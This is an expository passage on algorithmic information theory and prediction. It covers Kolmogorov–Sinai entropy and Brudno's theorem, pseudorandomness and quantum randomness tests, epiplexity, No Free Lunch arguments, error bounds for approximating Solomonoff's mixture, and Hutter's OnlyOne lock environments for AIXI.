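The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy measures how fast a system reveals information about its state. Take a map T and a probability distribution m over states that T leaves unchanged, and divide the states into finitely many cells. The observer sees only which cell the state is in. The entropy of the division P is

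H(P) = −Σ m(A) log₂ m(A)

where A runs over the cells. Watching for n steps divides the starting states more finely, since two starts now belong together only if they give the same n observations. If H_n is the entropy of this finer division, then H_n/n approaches a limit h(P), the entropy rate of the observations. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy h is the least upper bound of h(P) over all finite divisions. A division attains it if the complete series of observations, continued forever, determines the start.

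For the doubling map with uniformly distributed states, the two cells are the halves of the interval. After n steps there are 2^n pieces, each of length 2^(−n), so H_n = n bits and h = 1 bit per step.

The logistic map, which biologists have used as a model of animal populations, replaces x by 4x(1 − x). If x is written as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1, each step doubles θ, because sin²(2πθ) = 4 sin²(πθ) cos²(πθ). An observer who records at each step whether x is at least one half learns whether the first two binary digits of the current θ differ. Anyone who has this record and knows the first digit of the initial θ can reconstruct the rest. When θ is uniformly distributed, the entropy is again 1 bit per step. If x starts at 1/3, the next exact states are 8/9, 32/81, 6272/6561 and so on. They never repeat, because the denominator squares at every step, but a short program can calculate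 them all.

With 3.2 in place of 4, the sequence from almost every starting value ends up alternating between about 0.513 and 0.799. The entropy is zero and the history is simple, so a nonlinear formula alone does not produce complexity.

Brudno's theorem, from the early 1980s, connects entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. It applies to ergodic systems, which do not split into separate regions that the state can never leave. In the version that Zimmermann (2021) gives in *Fiber entropy and algorithmic complexity of random orbits*, the complexity of the observations satisfies

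K(x_1...x_n) / n → h(P)

for all starts except a set of probability zero. The left side refers to a single history and makes no mention of probabilities, while the right side refers only to probabilities. The fractional part of π belongs to the exceptional set, since its complexity per step tends to zero although h(P) = 1.

Galatolo and colleagues replace "almost all" with a specific condition: if a program can calculate both the map and the distribution, the equation holds for every starting state that is random in Martin-Löf's sense. They note that it is harder to check whether the distribution is computable than whether the map is. A single map can preserve infinitely many distributions, many of which no program can calculate. A short formula for the dynamics therefore doesn't guarantee a computable environment, though the physically relevant distributions are computable in several classes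 of systems.

Brudno's original theorem does not require the system's rule to be computable. For example, a pointer could turn by the same angle at every step, where no program can calculate the angle, while an observer records only whether it points left or right. This system has zero entropy. The record over n steps depends on only the first few digits of the angle and the starting position, so its complexity grows like log n, even though no finite program can give the exact rule.

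### What finite precision changes

An instrument that reads ten binary digits of the doubling map's state delivers ten bits per cycle. The first reading contains ten new bits, but each later one repeats nine and adds one. After k cycles the agent has received 10k bits, with a complexity of about k + 9. A more precise instrument reveals each digit earlier but doesn't increase the rate at which new digits appear. If the instrument's last digit were pure measurement error, the complexity would grow by two bits per cycle, one from the system and one from the instrument.

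Finite precision also lets Brudno's theorem hold without requiring computability. Galatolo and colleagues explain that in the spaces the theorem covers, an instrument of limited precision can distinguish only finitely many states. In spaces without this property, one can construct systems in which the complexity of a history is unrelated to the dynamics.

Limited precision in the system itself matters more. A computer that stores x in 53 binary digits reaches 0 after at most 53 steps of the doubling map and stays there. A physical system may not contain infinitely many digits either. If the interval were a meter long, the leading bit after 33 steps would depend on a detail about as wide as an atom. Soon after that, chaos would amplify quantum effects and outside disturbances, so the two sources of noise that Hutter names may often be the same.

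Zimmermann extends Brudno's theorem to systems in which an outside random process picks the map at each step. The complexity of the full record grows at the rate for the random choices plus the rate for the states given those choices. Suppose a coin decides at each step whether to double or triple x modulo 1. The coin contributes 1 bit per step, and the stretching contributes the average of log₂ 2 and log₂ 3, about 1.29 bits. An observer who sees the coin and a sufficiently fine division of the states gets a history whose complexity grows by about 2.29 bits per step.

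### Noise that has a short program

The digits of π look random only until someone thinks of π. Cryptographers want sequences that stay unpredictable even when everyone knows the method. A pseudorandom generator is a function G that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition. For every test D that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of k, the difference

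| Pr[D(G(seed)) = 1] − Pr[D(coin flips) = 1] |

must shrink faster than 1/k^c for every c. An equivalent condition is that no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Whether such generators exist is unproved. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography relies on that assumption. One practical method encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the secret key.

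Suppose an agent's inputs come from such a generator, with a 10,000-bit program and a 256-bit seed. The history complexity never exceeds about 10,300 bits plus the bits that state its length. The universal mixture makes at most about 10,300 mistakes and then predicts almost perfectly. A real observer who knows the generator but not the seed could try every seed, but at 10^18 seeds per second this would take more than 10^51 years. The guarantee for the universal mixture is correct, but it doesn't help an observer with limited computing time.

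In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Jürgen Schmidhuber conjectures that all physical randomness is pseudorandom. He describes a universe in which a finite program calculates each state from the previous one and some noise, and a pseudorandom subroutine supplies the noise. He predicts that beta decay and the collapse of quantum wave functions follow undiscovered patterns produced by a short, fast program.

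Schmidhuber's argument depends on the prior probabilities he assigns to possible universes. He considers an efficient way of running all programs in parallel, in which a program of n bits gets about 2^(−n) of the computing time. A history that no program shorter than n bits can produce then appears only after about 2^n steps. He postulates that all histories that take longer than t steps have a combined prior probability proportional to 1/t. Histories with more than a thousand bits of genuine noise therefore have a combined probability of the order of 2^(−1000).

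The expectation of pseudorandomness comes almost entirely from the postulate. Under Solomonoff's weights, each individual noisy history is also improbable, but there are so many of them that the fair coin as a whole keeps a weight of about 2^(−100). A preference for short programs alone gives no reason to expect pseudorandomness before looking at the data.

### Are quantum bits algorithmically random?

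Bell's theorem restricts Schmidhuber's conjecture but does not refute it. The theorem, which *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) reviews, is that no theory in which particles carry local instructions can reproduce all the correlations quantum mechanics predicts. Schmidhuber allows for this by saying the hidden patterns may be nonlocal.

A stronger argument concerns computability directly. *How Real is Incomputability in Physics?* (2023) presents a proof that certain quantum measurements, repeated forever, yield a sequence that no program can calculate. If a program could calculate it, one could know each outcome in advance with certainty, and by a principle that goes back to Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, the outcome would have been a definite property of the system before the measurement. But a refinement of the Kochen–Specker theorem excludes definite values for these measurements,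 provided that a value cannot depend on which compatible measurements accompany it. Someone who shares Schmidhuber's view has to reject one of these premises, for example by letting the hidden program take the whole experimental arrangement into account.

The proof shows that the sequence is bi-immune, meaning that no program can list, without error, infinitely many places where it has a 1 or infinitely many where it has a 0. This is weaker than what Hutter's first statement needs. For example, a sequence can record the first of a series of coin flips once, the second twice, the third four times, and so on, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A program that could list infinitely many 1s in this sequence could also list infinitely many heads among the flips, which is impossible for a typical series. The same argument applies to 0s and tails, so the sequence is bi-immune. Yet its first k bits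 contain only about log₂ k flips, so its complexity grows no faster than for π. Showing linear growth requires the probabilities that quantum mechanics assigns to the outcomes. If successive bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the growth is linear with probability one. Kavulich, Van Deren and Schlosshauer (2021), in *Searching for evidence of algorithmic randomness and incomputability*, note that nobody knows whether any quantum device produces Martin-Löf random sequences with certainty.

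Several groups have looked for a difference in the bits themselves. Calude, Dinneen and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Evidence of Quantum Randomness Incomputability*, introduced comparing how well quantum and pseudorandom bits perform in an algorithm that needs random numbers. The later experiments use a test for primes. To check a number n, the test draws numbers between 1 and n − 1 and does a quick calculation with each. At least half of the possible draws show that a composite n is composite, and no draw mislabels a prime.

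Chaitin and Schwartz proved in 1978 that a randomized primality test always detects a composite n if its random choices are drawn from a sufficiently long incompressible string. For any given n, only a tiny fraction of strings make the test fail, so a failing string could be compressed by stating n and the string's place in the list of failures.

Abbott, Calude and colleagues (2018), in *Experimentally Probing the Algorithmic Randomness and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness*, applied this idea to 80 strings of 67 million bits from each of six sources: a superconducting quantum device, the digits of π and four software generators. They used the strings to expose all 246,683 Carmichael numbers of up to 16 digits, which are composites that pass a simpler test for primes. They found no difference between the sources in the number of draws needed. The quantum strings used significantly fewer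 bits than most of the others, but when Abbott and colleagues swapped all the zeros and ones, the same strings needed more. Swapping leaves Kolmogorov complexity practically unchanged, so they attributed the effect to the device's slight bias toward one value. They also counted how often entire strings failed to expose small composites such as 9 and 15. The quantum device differed from three of the generators on this count, but only before the swap, and they did not explain this result.

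Kavulich and colleagues repeated the experiment with strings of 1.68 billion bits, two other quantum devices and four software generators. They found no difference that pointed to incomputability. One of their devices was so slow that they had to build each string from about 26,000 copies of the same 64,000 bits. Yet the number of draws needed to expose the Carmichael numbers did not differ for these strings. The measure can therefore fail to detect that a string is compressible by a factor of more than 20,000.

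Longer strings would probably not help much. Finzi and colleagues explain why using quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom bits, anyone could detect the generator by timing it, which would contradict the definition of a good generator. The same reasoning applies to the test for primes, which is also a fast algorithm. Two of the generators in the 2021 experiment were the ciphers AES and Threefish. A clear difference between them and the quantum devices would have indicated a flaw in a device or a weakness in a cipher. One should expect no difference whether or not quantum bits are computable.

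No test can show that a finite record came from an uncomputable source, because every finite record is also the beginning of some computable sequence. Abbott and colleagues imagine a sealed device that prints the digits of π from the ten-billionth bit onward. It would pass the standard statistical tests, and its entropy, estimated from the output, would be close to that of a perfect source. Nor can anyone prove that a particular record is highly complex. By a theorem of Gregory Chaitin, every consistent formal system of mathematics has a limit L and cannot prove that any specific string has complexity above L. Finzi and colleagues put L at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. Evidence of randomness therefore has to come from analysing the process that made the record. *Testing the 3D QRNG by Undoing* (2026) certifies a quantum generator by checking the physical measurement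 rather than relying on statistical tests of the output.

### Observers with limited computing power

Adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity does not fully capture what a real observer can learn. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. The output of a pseudorandom generator still counts as simple by this measure, because a short program containing the generator and the seed runs quickly, even though it is hard for an observer to find that program.

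Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey research on how hard it is to find or recognize short programs that print a given string quickly. In a standard version of the problem, the task is to decide, given a string x, a time t and a size s, whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. A fast and reliable method would break every pseudorandom generator, since generated strings have such programs and most sequences of coin flips don't. So if secure generators exist, no such method does.

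The survey also covers the opposite direction, from estimating complexity to making predictions. An observer who could estimate how much each possible next bit adds to the complexity of the history could favor the bit that adds less, which is roughly what the universal mixture does. Goldberg and colleagues examine when such estimates, with a time limit, make an efficient version of Solomonoff's method possible. They report that in certain settings efficient learning is possible exactly when a corresponding problem about complexity is easy. In many cases it is enough to tell structured strings from random ones, without finding the short programs that produce them.

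Some familiar rules about complexity fail when computation time is limited. Without a time limit, the complexity of a pair equals the complexity of one part plus the complexity of the other given the first, apart from small terms. Two random thousand-bit primes together have a complexity of nearly 2,000 bits, and so does their product N, because N determines the primes. But if factoring is hard, a fast program that receives N may still need hundreds of extra bits to print them.

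Finzi and colleagues measure what such an observer can learn with a quantity they call epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. Let X be random data of n bits, and consider only programs P that calculate probabilities for the data within a time limit T. Let P* be the one that minimizes

length(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of P* is the epiplexity S_T, and the expected surprise of the data under P* is the time-bounded entropy H_T. This is close to Kolmogorov's division of a record into a model and leftover noise, except that the model must run within a time limit and the data come from a distribution. Changing the time limit can move information between the model and the noise.

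For a pseudorandom generator they prove that

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε

for polynomial time limits, where ε is the largest advantage that any fast test can achieve and c is a constant. A fast observer thus sees almost n bits of noise and practically nothing to learn, although the true entropy is only the k bits of the seed. For such an observer, a deterministic world with a short program can look just like a coin.

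Chaos produces structure as well as apparent noise. An observer of the logistic map who can't follow the exact state can still learn how often x falls in each range. x is below 0.1 about 20% of the time and above 0.9 another 20%, but between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 6%. These frequencies follow from the formula 4x(1 − x), though they aren't explicit in it. Finzi and colleagues give a richer example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Patterns appear that travel across the grid and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell and wouldn't need to learn about these patterns, but a limited observer does better by learning what kinds there are and how they behave.

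The model that suits a limited observer can therefore be longer than the rules of the world. Kolmogorov complexity does not allow a comparable increase, because running a short program on x produces an output whose complexity exceeds K(x) by at most about the length of the program. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned chess and other games by playing against itself. The rules of the games and the learning method are both short, yet the resulting neural network is large and plays better than any human.

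Epiplexity can be estimated by training a neural network. The network's loss is its average surprise per symbol, which falls as it learns. A simple estimate of epiplexity is the total surprise during training in excess of the final level. This resembles the universal mixture's extra surprise from not knowing the rules, which is at most K(μ) bits. That bound does not apply to a network, because it may have to learn regularities that a predictor with unlimited computation would calculate from the rules. A small K(μ) therefore does not guarantee that an agent with limited computation will learn quickly.

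It is less clear how much new structure a simple deterministic world can provide. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n. They call this a very modest amount, far below what they find in some natural data. The proof doesn't identify a particular source with this growth.

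## A world whose rules are a random table

The noisy camera and the chaotic map both had short rules, while the world at the other extreme has no pattern behind its data. Suppose a table has 19 rows, numbered 0 to 18, and someone fills each row with a whole number from 0 to 18 by spinning a wheel with 19 pockets. In each cycle the agent gets the number of a new row, guesses the entry and then sees it. This is the puzzle of Ebtekar and colleagues, in which 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11 and an observer has to say where 0 goes, except that here every table is equally likely.

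### Why no learner beats chance on average

Three observations fix three rows. Each of the other 16 rows can still contain any of 19 numbers, so 19^16 tables remain. Whichever number goes in row 0, the other 15 rows are still free, which leaves 19^15 tables, about 15 quintillion. By the same counting, if a function maps n inputs to k possible outputs and an observer has seen its values at m inputs, k^(n−m) functions fit those observations. For each new input and each possible output, k^(n−m−1) of those functions give that output.

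This is a No Free Lunch theorem. All the remaining tables would have produced the same observations, so a learner that relies on the observations makes the same guess for all of them, and that guess is right for exactly one table in 19. A learner can therefore beat chance on some tables only by doing worse than chance on others.

Statistical methods predict unobserved rows no better than guessing. A Bayesian who starts by giving all tables equal probability still gives each number a probability of 1/19 in any unobserved row, whether after 3 observations or 18. A frequentist could draw tables at random from those that fit the 3 observations and test each on five new rows. A table passes with a probability of one in 2,476,099. If the frequentist keeps drawing until one passes, that table is right on eight rows, but its other 11 entries are as random as before.

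The standard advice in learning theory is to choose from a small class of functions, because a small class is unlikely to contain one that fits the data by luck. The functions ax + b, computed modulo 19, form a class of 361. Exactly one of them fits the three observations, the function that returns every number unchanged. The functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b, also computed modulo 19, form a class of the same size, and again exactly one fits, the cubic that sends 0 to 9. Ebtekar and colleagues concede that choosing the second class feels like cheating, since they built it around the data, but they point out that nothing in the data favors the first.

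A larger class that contains both does not settle the matter either. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and 19 of them fit:

x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), for c = 0, 1, ..., 18

At x = 0 these cubics equal 9c, which takes each of the 19 possible values once as c varies. Restricting the search to cubics therefore reduces the candidates from 288 quintillion to 19 without making any answer more likely than another.

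### Experience with earlier tables

Solving earlier puzzles doesn't help an observer predict the next table if every possible series of tables counts equally. Suppose the observer has solved a thousand puzzles, and each time the table left every number unchanged. There are 19^19 possible tables, about 2 × 10^24. If we number them, the series of puzzles is itself a table, in which row i contains the number of the i-th solution. The observer knows the first thousand rows, and the earlier count applies with 19^19 possible entries in place of 19. So among all the series that fit the record, each of the 19^19 tables comes next equally often.

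Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same argument to evolution. They imagine an unlimited population of creatures, each with one function fixed in its genes. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all survivors return those three numbers correctly. But if the original population contained every function in equal proportions, only one survivor in 19 gets through the fourth day, the same share as on the first. Selection changes the population just as Bayes's rule changes a probability distribution, so it leads to adaptation only if some functions were more common than others at the start. They argue that this was true of real life, because molecules form simple circuits more often than complicated ones.

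### Rules as long as the data

Written as a single binary number, the 19-row table takes 81 bits. At that size, the fixed overhead of any program matters as much as the table, so suppose instead that the table has a million rows and that the agent sees them in order. The entries take about 4.25 million bits, and a random table almost certainly has no description much shorter than that. The rules behind the first k entries must include those entries, so K(μ_k) grows by 4.25 bits per row, as fast as the data. The compressibility assumption therefore fails throughout, whereas for the camera it failed only briefly at the start.

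Solomonoff's bound then guarantees nothing. It limits the total squared error to (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ), or about 0.35 for each bit of the table, while giving even odds on every bit produces a squared error of only 0.25 per bit. The mistake bound also guarantees nothing, because it allows 4.25 million mistakes in 4.25 million bits.

If the agent goes through the same table a hundred times, however, the data become a hundred times longer than the rules. The assumption then holds again, and the universal mixture predicts the later passes almost perfectly. The assumption fails when the agent keeps meeting new rows. If the table had one row for each possible camera frame, Hutter's agent would nearly always meet new rows, however long it lived, because its frames hardly ever recur.

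As with the fair coin, a short probabilistic rule of perhaps a hundred bits describes the random table. Solomonoff's bound is strong relative to this rule, but it guarantees only that the agent soon gives every number a probability close to 1/19.

### The cost of approximating the mixture

For the exact universal mixture, the limit on errors grows in proportion to K(μ), so rules that are five times as long can cost five times as much. As Li and Teng found, an approximate predictor ρ can pay far more for complex rules. If η is its gap, the average extra surprise described in the camera example, then for every computable environment μ

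total squared error of ρ ≤ 1.10 · (K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ))

The sum here includes the squared errors for both possible next bits, so the corresponding limit for the exact mixture is ln 2 · K(μ), twice the earlier figure. The factor 2^K(μ) arises because μ makes up only about 2^(−K(μ)) of the mixture. If the whole gap fell within that share, the extra surprise for an agent in μ would be η · 2^K(μ).

To show that errors of this size can occur, Li and Teng use a world that begins like a random table. The probabilities that ξ assigns to the 2^n strings of n bits add up to at most one, so some string h has a probability q of at most 2^(−n). Their world prints h and then zeros forever. Describing its rules takes about n bits, plus a few more for the length of h.

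The construction from the camera example then applies, with even odds replacing the next η/q predictions after h. The gap stays within η, because each history where a prediction is replaced has probability at most q under the mixture, and even odds add at most one bit of surprise there. An agent in this world encounters every altered prediction, and each adds ½ to its squared error.

Because the rules must also specify the length of h, this world's complexity is slightly more than n bits, and the argument falls a little short of the upper limit. Li and Teng close this gap by using openings that encode their own length: m ones, then a zero, then m patternless bits. For infinitely many worlds of this kind, the worst error is of order K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ), so only the constant in their upper limit could be improved.

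With a gap of one millionth of a bit, the figures are:

| | K(μ) = 20 | K(μ) = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for the exact mixture | 13.9 | 69.3 |
| η · 2^K(μ) | 1.05 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Limit for the approximation | 23 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

The second term overtakes the first when the rules are about 25 bits long. Once the rules reach about 68 bits, the bad predictions could fill the entire lifetime of Hutter's agent, which receives about 2^48 bits. For 100-bit rules, the gap would have to be about 8 × 10^(−31) bits to bring the second term down to one.

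On average, however, ρ predicts almost as well as ξ. If one draws the environment according to the prior weights, the average error of ρ equals that of ξ plus the squared difference between the two on histories drawn from the mixture. This squared difference is at most ln 2 · η, or 0.0000007 here. A world with 100-bit rules can produce an error of 10^24, but its weight of about 2^(−100) cancels the factor 2^100. Averaging the worst-case limits would not give this result, because each of infinitely many worlds would contribute about η. The actual average stays small because all the worlds share the same gap between ρ and ξ, so ρ can't be at its worst in every world.

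Li and Teng also cover the cases between one world and the average over all worlds. For a family of worlds, the limit on the extra error depends on the family's total weight. All random tables of one size might together have a weight of 2^(−20), although each has far less. With the same gap, the extra error averaged over the family is then at most about 21, compared with a mixture made for that family alone. The error can still be very large for a particular table, but not for a typical one. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add examples of important but rare tasks to a model's training data, since the limit depends on the family's share of that data.

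### How complex a computable predictor has to be

Putnam's argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, adds that this sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program can print it using only the predictor and a few lines that reverse each guess.

Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, meaning it makes only finitely many mistakes on each. Then its own contrary sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity must be at least n minus a constant. More computing time or data doesn't lower this bound, because the proof already allows unlimited amounts of both.

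Predictors of about this complexity do exist. Legg's construction stores the number h of programs of at most n bits that print an endless sequence. Storing h takes roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits. To predict the bit after a record of length k, the predictor runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then predicts bit k + 1 from one whose first k bits match the record. Once the record is long enough to distinguish the h sequences, the predictor makes no more mistakes.

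Complex rules do not always require a complex predictor. A program that always guesses 0 eventually succeeds in Li and Teng's first world, however long the patternless opening. A short program that looks for repetitions can learn any table that the world repeats. Legg therefore suggests a second measure of a sequence's complexity, the length of the shortest predictor that learns it. For a repeating random table, this length is tiny even though K is huge. But Legg also proves that for every n there are sequences for which both measures are close to n, so some complex worlds do require a complex predictor.

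Legg also finds that some predictors are very powerful even though nobody can prove it. A proof that a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n would also prove that the predictor's own complexity is at least about n. By Chaitin's theorem, no consistent formal system can prove such a bound once n is large enough.

### A guarantee for any data

Solomonoff's bound compares the universal mixture with the true source of the data. In *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) calls a method universally reliable if, whatever the source, it does not do much worse than someone who knows that source. He calls a method universally optimal if, on any data, it does not do much worse than any other method. Universal optimality requires no assumption about the world.

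For every sequence x and every computable predictor ν,

(−log₂ ξ(x)) − (−log₂ ν(x)) ≤ K(ν)

The left side is the regret of the mixture, its extra surprise compared with the rival ν. The derivation is the same as for the camera and does not require that ν produced x. The data may come from a random table, a source that no program can compute, or an adversary who knows ξ. The bound is useful as long as the rival has a short program.

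For the million-row table, a rival that gives each number a probability of 1/19 has a total surprise of 4.25 million bits, and the mixture exceeds this by at most about a hundred. If the table has no shorter description, a rival with a thousand-bit program can improve on this total by only about a thousand bits. The mixture therefore does nearly as well as any short rival, but none of them does much better than guessing. Only a rival whose program contains much of the table can do far better. So the compressibility assumption is needed to guarantee good predictions, but not to guarantee that no short rival will do much better than the mixture.

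In the 2026 chapter cited earlier, Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but argued that it succeeds if any method does. Sterkenburg points out that low regret is a weaker property. If a rival's predictions become correct so slowly that its total surprise grows without limit, the bound does not guarantee that the mixture's predictions will become correct too.

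He considers it a more serious difficulty that the mixture, unlike its rivals, is not a method that someone could carry out. Leonid Levin's version of the theory enlarges the class of rivals to everything that a program can approximate from below, which includes the mixture. But a prediction is a ratio of two probabilities. As a program raises its estimates of both, the ratio may rise or fall, and one never knows how far it is from its final value. Anyone who wants a prediction therefore has to stop the calculation early. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and no longer universal. If no program can make that decision, Sterkenburg argues, the mixture is not within practical reach.

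### When background information is free

The regret bound is weak against specialized rivals. A weather model that includes decades of measurements has a very long program, so the bound would allow it an enormous advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving the learner access to everything it already has. They add a second tape q to the universal computer, which could contain a hard disk and a copy of the World Wide Web, and call this the learner's information vantage point. M^q(x) is then the probability that a random program with access to q prints an output that starts with x. The information that a string p contains about x beyond what is in q is

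I(p : x | q) = log₂ M^(p,q)(x) − log₂ M^q(x)

I(p : x | q) is the number of bits by which access to p reduces the surprise of x. The regret of M^q against a predictor with program p is provably at most I(p : x | q) plus a constant.

The length of the rival's program no longer matters. Even a billion-bit program doesn't count if it is already on the tape or is mostly a random seed unrelated to the data. The paper also proves that no short program can create information about x, even if it uses random bits. So an engineer who starts from q can't write a much better predictor, except by luck.

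If the million-row table is on the learner's disk, a short program can look it up, and the rule complexity given q falls from 4.25 million bits to perhaps a few hundred. Storing every possible table would be useless, however. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Jorge Luis Borges's story of a library containing every possible 410-page book, where directions to a particular book would generally be as long as its text. Likewise, on a disk with all 19^19 small tables, the address of the right one would take 81 bits, as many as the table itself.

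This gives the puzzle's intuitive answer a different justification. After seeing only that 4 goes to 4, a learner can easily write a program that picks the function that leaves every number unchanged. To single out the cubic, it would need all three observations or the equivalent information. The preference for 0 then reflects which programs the learner can write, and requires no claim that nature is simple. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their learner may still predict badly, but they guarantee that no realistic alternative would do much better.

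### The choice of universal computer

Every bound in this section depends on the universal computer used to measure program lengths. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of zeros. On a "natural" machine, the program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On a "gruesome" machine, the program that prints zeros forever is longer, so an agent using that machine may expect a 1 after ten zeros. "Gruesome" alludes to Nelson Goodman's invented color "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed.

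Leike and Hutter describe a universal machine on which every program is longer than m bits. On this machine even a row of zeros has a complexity above m, so the mistake bound does not rule out m mistakes in predicting it. A standard machine can imitate this one with a short translator that specifies little more than the number m, but the reverse translator takes m bits. Requiring short translators in both directions would therefore exclude this machine, but that requirement presupposes a standard machine.

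Leike and Hutter also report an attempt by Markus Müller to do without one. He considered a process in which universal machines imitate one another, with probabilities that depend on the lengths of the translators. He looked for a distribution over machines that the process would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists. Hutter called formally identifying natural machines the most important open problem in the field, and probably the hardest.

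The choice of machine matters even more for approximate predictors. Li and Teng consider a predictor that approximates the mixture of one machine when the environments come from the prior of another. If the two complexities of an environment never differ by more than c bits, the upper bound on the average extra error is of order c + 4^c · η, where η is the approximation gap. If η is one millionth, the second term is about 1 at c = 10 and about 10^24 at c = 50. Translators between ordinary programming languages are much longer than 50 bits.

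Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a learner with access to a better computer can put an interpreter for it on the tape q, so the original choice of machine constrains the learner little. What belongs on the tape is then a question of fact about the learner, which is easier to answer than which machine is natural. But two learners with different tapes can still make different predictions from the same data, and the theorem doesn't show that either is right.

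Sterkenburg doubts that the universal mixture gives practical guidance, even as an ideal to approximate. He argues that for any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time under which that method counts as an approximation, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out no computable method. He also questions the role of simplicity, because the proof that the mixture learns every computable environment requires only that each environment has some positive weight, not that shorter programs get more. In his view, researchers should examine which assumptions each learning method makes and where they hold.

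His point about simplicity is correct for convergence in the limit. But over a finite history, the weights also determine how large the regret can be, and an environment with a weight of 2^(−1,000,000) may take a million bits to learn. The objection that the ideal excludes nothing is harder to answer. The version with a vantage point avoids it only if one fixes the machine and the tape before choosing the method.

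### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff's theory can't rely on both of their standard replies to critics at once. The first reply is that although different machines give different predictions, the predictions converge as data accumulate. The second is that although the mixture is uncomputable, programs can approximate it.

If two predictors give probability zero to the same events, their predictions converge with probability one. All universal mixtures meet this condition, because each gives every string at least a constant fraction of the probability that any other gives it. Computable predictors may not meet it, because each gives probability zero to its own contrary sequence, and another predictor may give that sequence a positive probability.

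In Neth's simplest example, one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and the other is certain that all bits are zeros. If the data are zeros forever, the first predictor always gives the next zero a probability of one half and an endless run of zeros a probability of zero. The second gives both a probability of one, so shared evidence never brings them closer together. This example is extreme, but Neth also cites a more general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one predictor gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first also gives positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement.

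One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same events. They would then all exclude certain computable sequences from the start, which assumes more about the world than that it is computable. Neth also considers the objection that a person's real beliefs could follow the uncomputable mixture, with the approximations only reporting them, and replies that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior.

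The dilemma also affects how to read Li and Teng's result. A predictor whose gap stayed finite over an endless future would learn every computable sequence, and by Putnam's argument no computable predictor does that. A real predictor can therefore have a gap of one millionth only over a limited stretch of data, and its gap must grow without bound as the stretch gets longer. The error limits still hold within that stretch, because the proof treats each length separately.

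The regret bound also holds in a weaker form. The surprise of a computable mixture of a limited pool of predictors never exceeds that of any member ν by more than log₂(1/w_ν) bits, where w_ν is that member's weight. Putnam's construction always yields a predictor that beats the mixture by an unlimited amount. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can add that predictor to the pool, but the same construction then yields another that beats the enlarged mixture. An agent with a finite lifetime needs only a pool containing a predictor that does well during that lifetime.

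## A lock with one correct combination

In the examples so far, an agent could learn the rules just by watching. Now suppose it has to open a lock. In each cycle it enters a 40-bit combination, and its only input is a reward, which is 1 if the combination was right and 0 if it was wrong. The right combination never changes and has no pattern. The rules take about 140 bits to describe, 40 for the combination and perhaps a hundred for everything else.

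Hutter calls environments of this kind OnlyOne. The class contains N environments, one for each patternless action that might be correct. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in, including AIXI, can only try one action after another. In N − 1 cycles it tests at most N − 1 actions, so there is always an environment in the class where all of them are wrong. Choosing at random doesn't help much, because any agent needs about N/2 trials on average over the class.

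For 40 bits, N is about 2^40, or 1.1 × 10^12. The agent in Hutter's illustration lives for 2^32 cycles, so it can try only 1/256 of the combinations. At 25 tries a second, trying them all would take about 1,400 years, and the agent lives for five and a half years.

N equals 2^K(μ) up to a constant factor, so an agent's errors can grow exponentially with the complexity of the rules, whereas a predictor's grow only linearly. If the agent guessed each of the 40 bits before seeing it, it would make at most 140 mistakes, because each mistake would at least halve the total weight of the remaining programs. A failed combination eliminates only one candidate in about 10^12, which provides about 1.3 × 10^(−12) bits of information.

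Hutter also derives an upper limit of order 2^K on the number of errors made by a version of AIXI that predicts a computable sequence of bits and learns only whether each guess was right. Every wrong guess eliminates at least one program no longer than the sequence's shortest program, and only about 2^K programs are that short. He suspects that this limit is far too high for sequences of bits, where a wrong guess reveals the right answer, and he could not construct a sequence that causes more than about K errors. But OnlyOne shows that the limit can't be improved in general when there are many possible actions.

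Hutter calls the exponential bound vacuous at the sizes he has in mind. Suppose half of the 2^16 bits his agent exchanges per cycle are its action. A patternless action is then 32,768 bits long. That is tiny compared with a history of 2^40 bits, so the compressibility assumption holds easily. But the agent lives for only 2^32 cycles, so it could err in every one and stay within the limit of 2^32768 errors. Hutter concludes that no interesting bound for deterministic environments can depend on K(μ) alone, and that this is not a weakness of AIXI, since it affects every unbiased agent.

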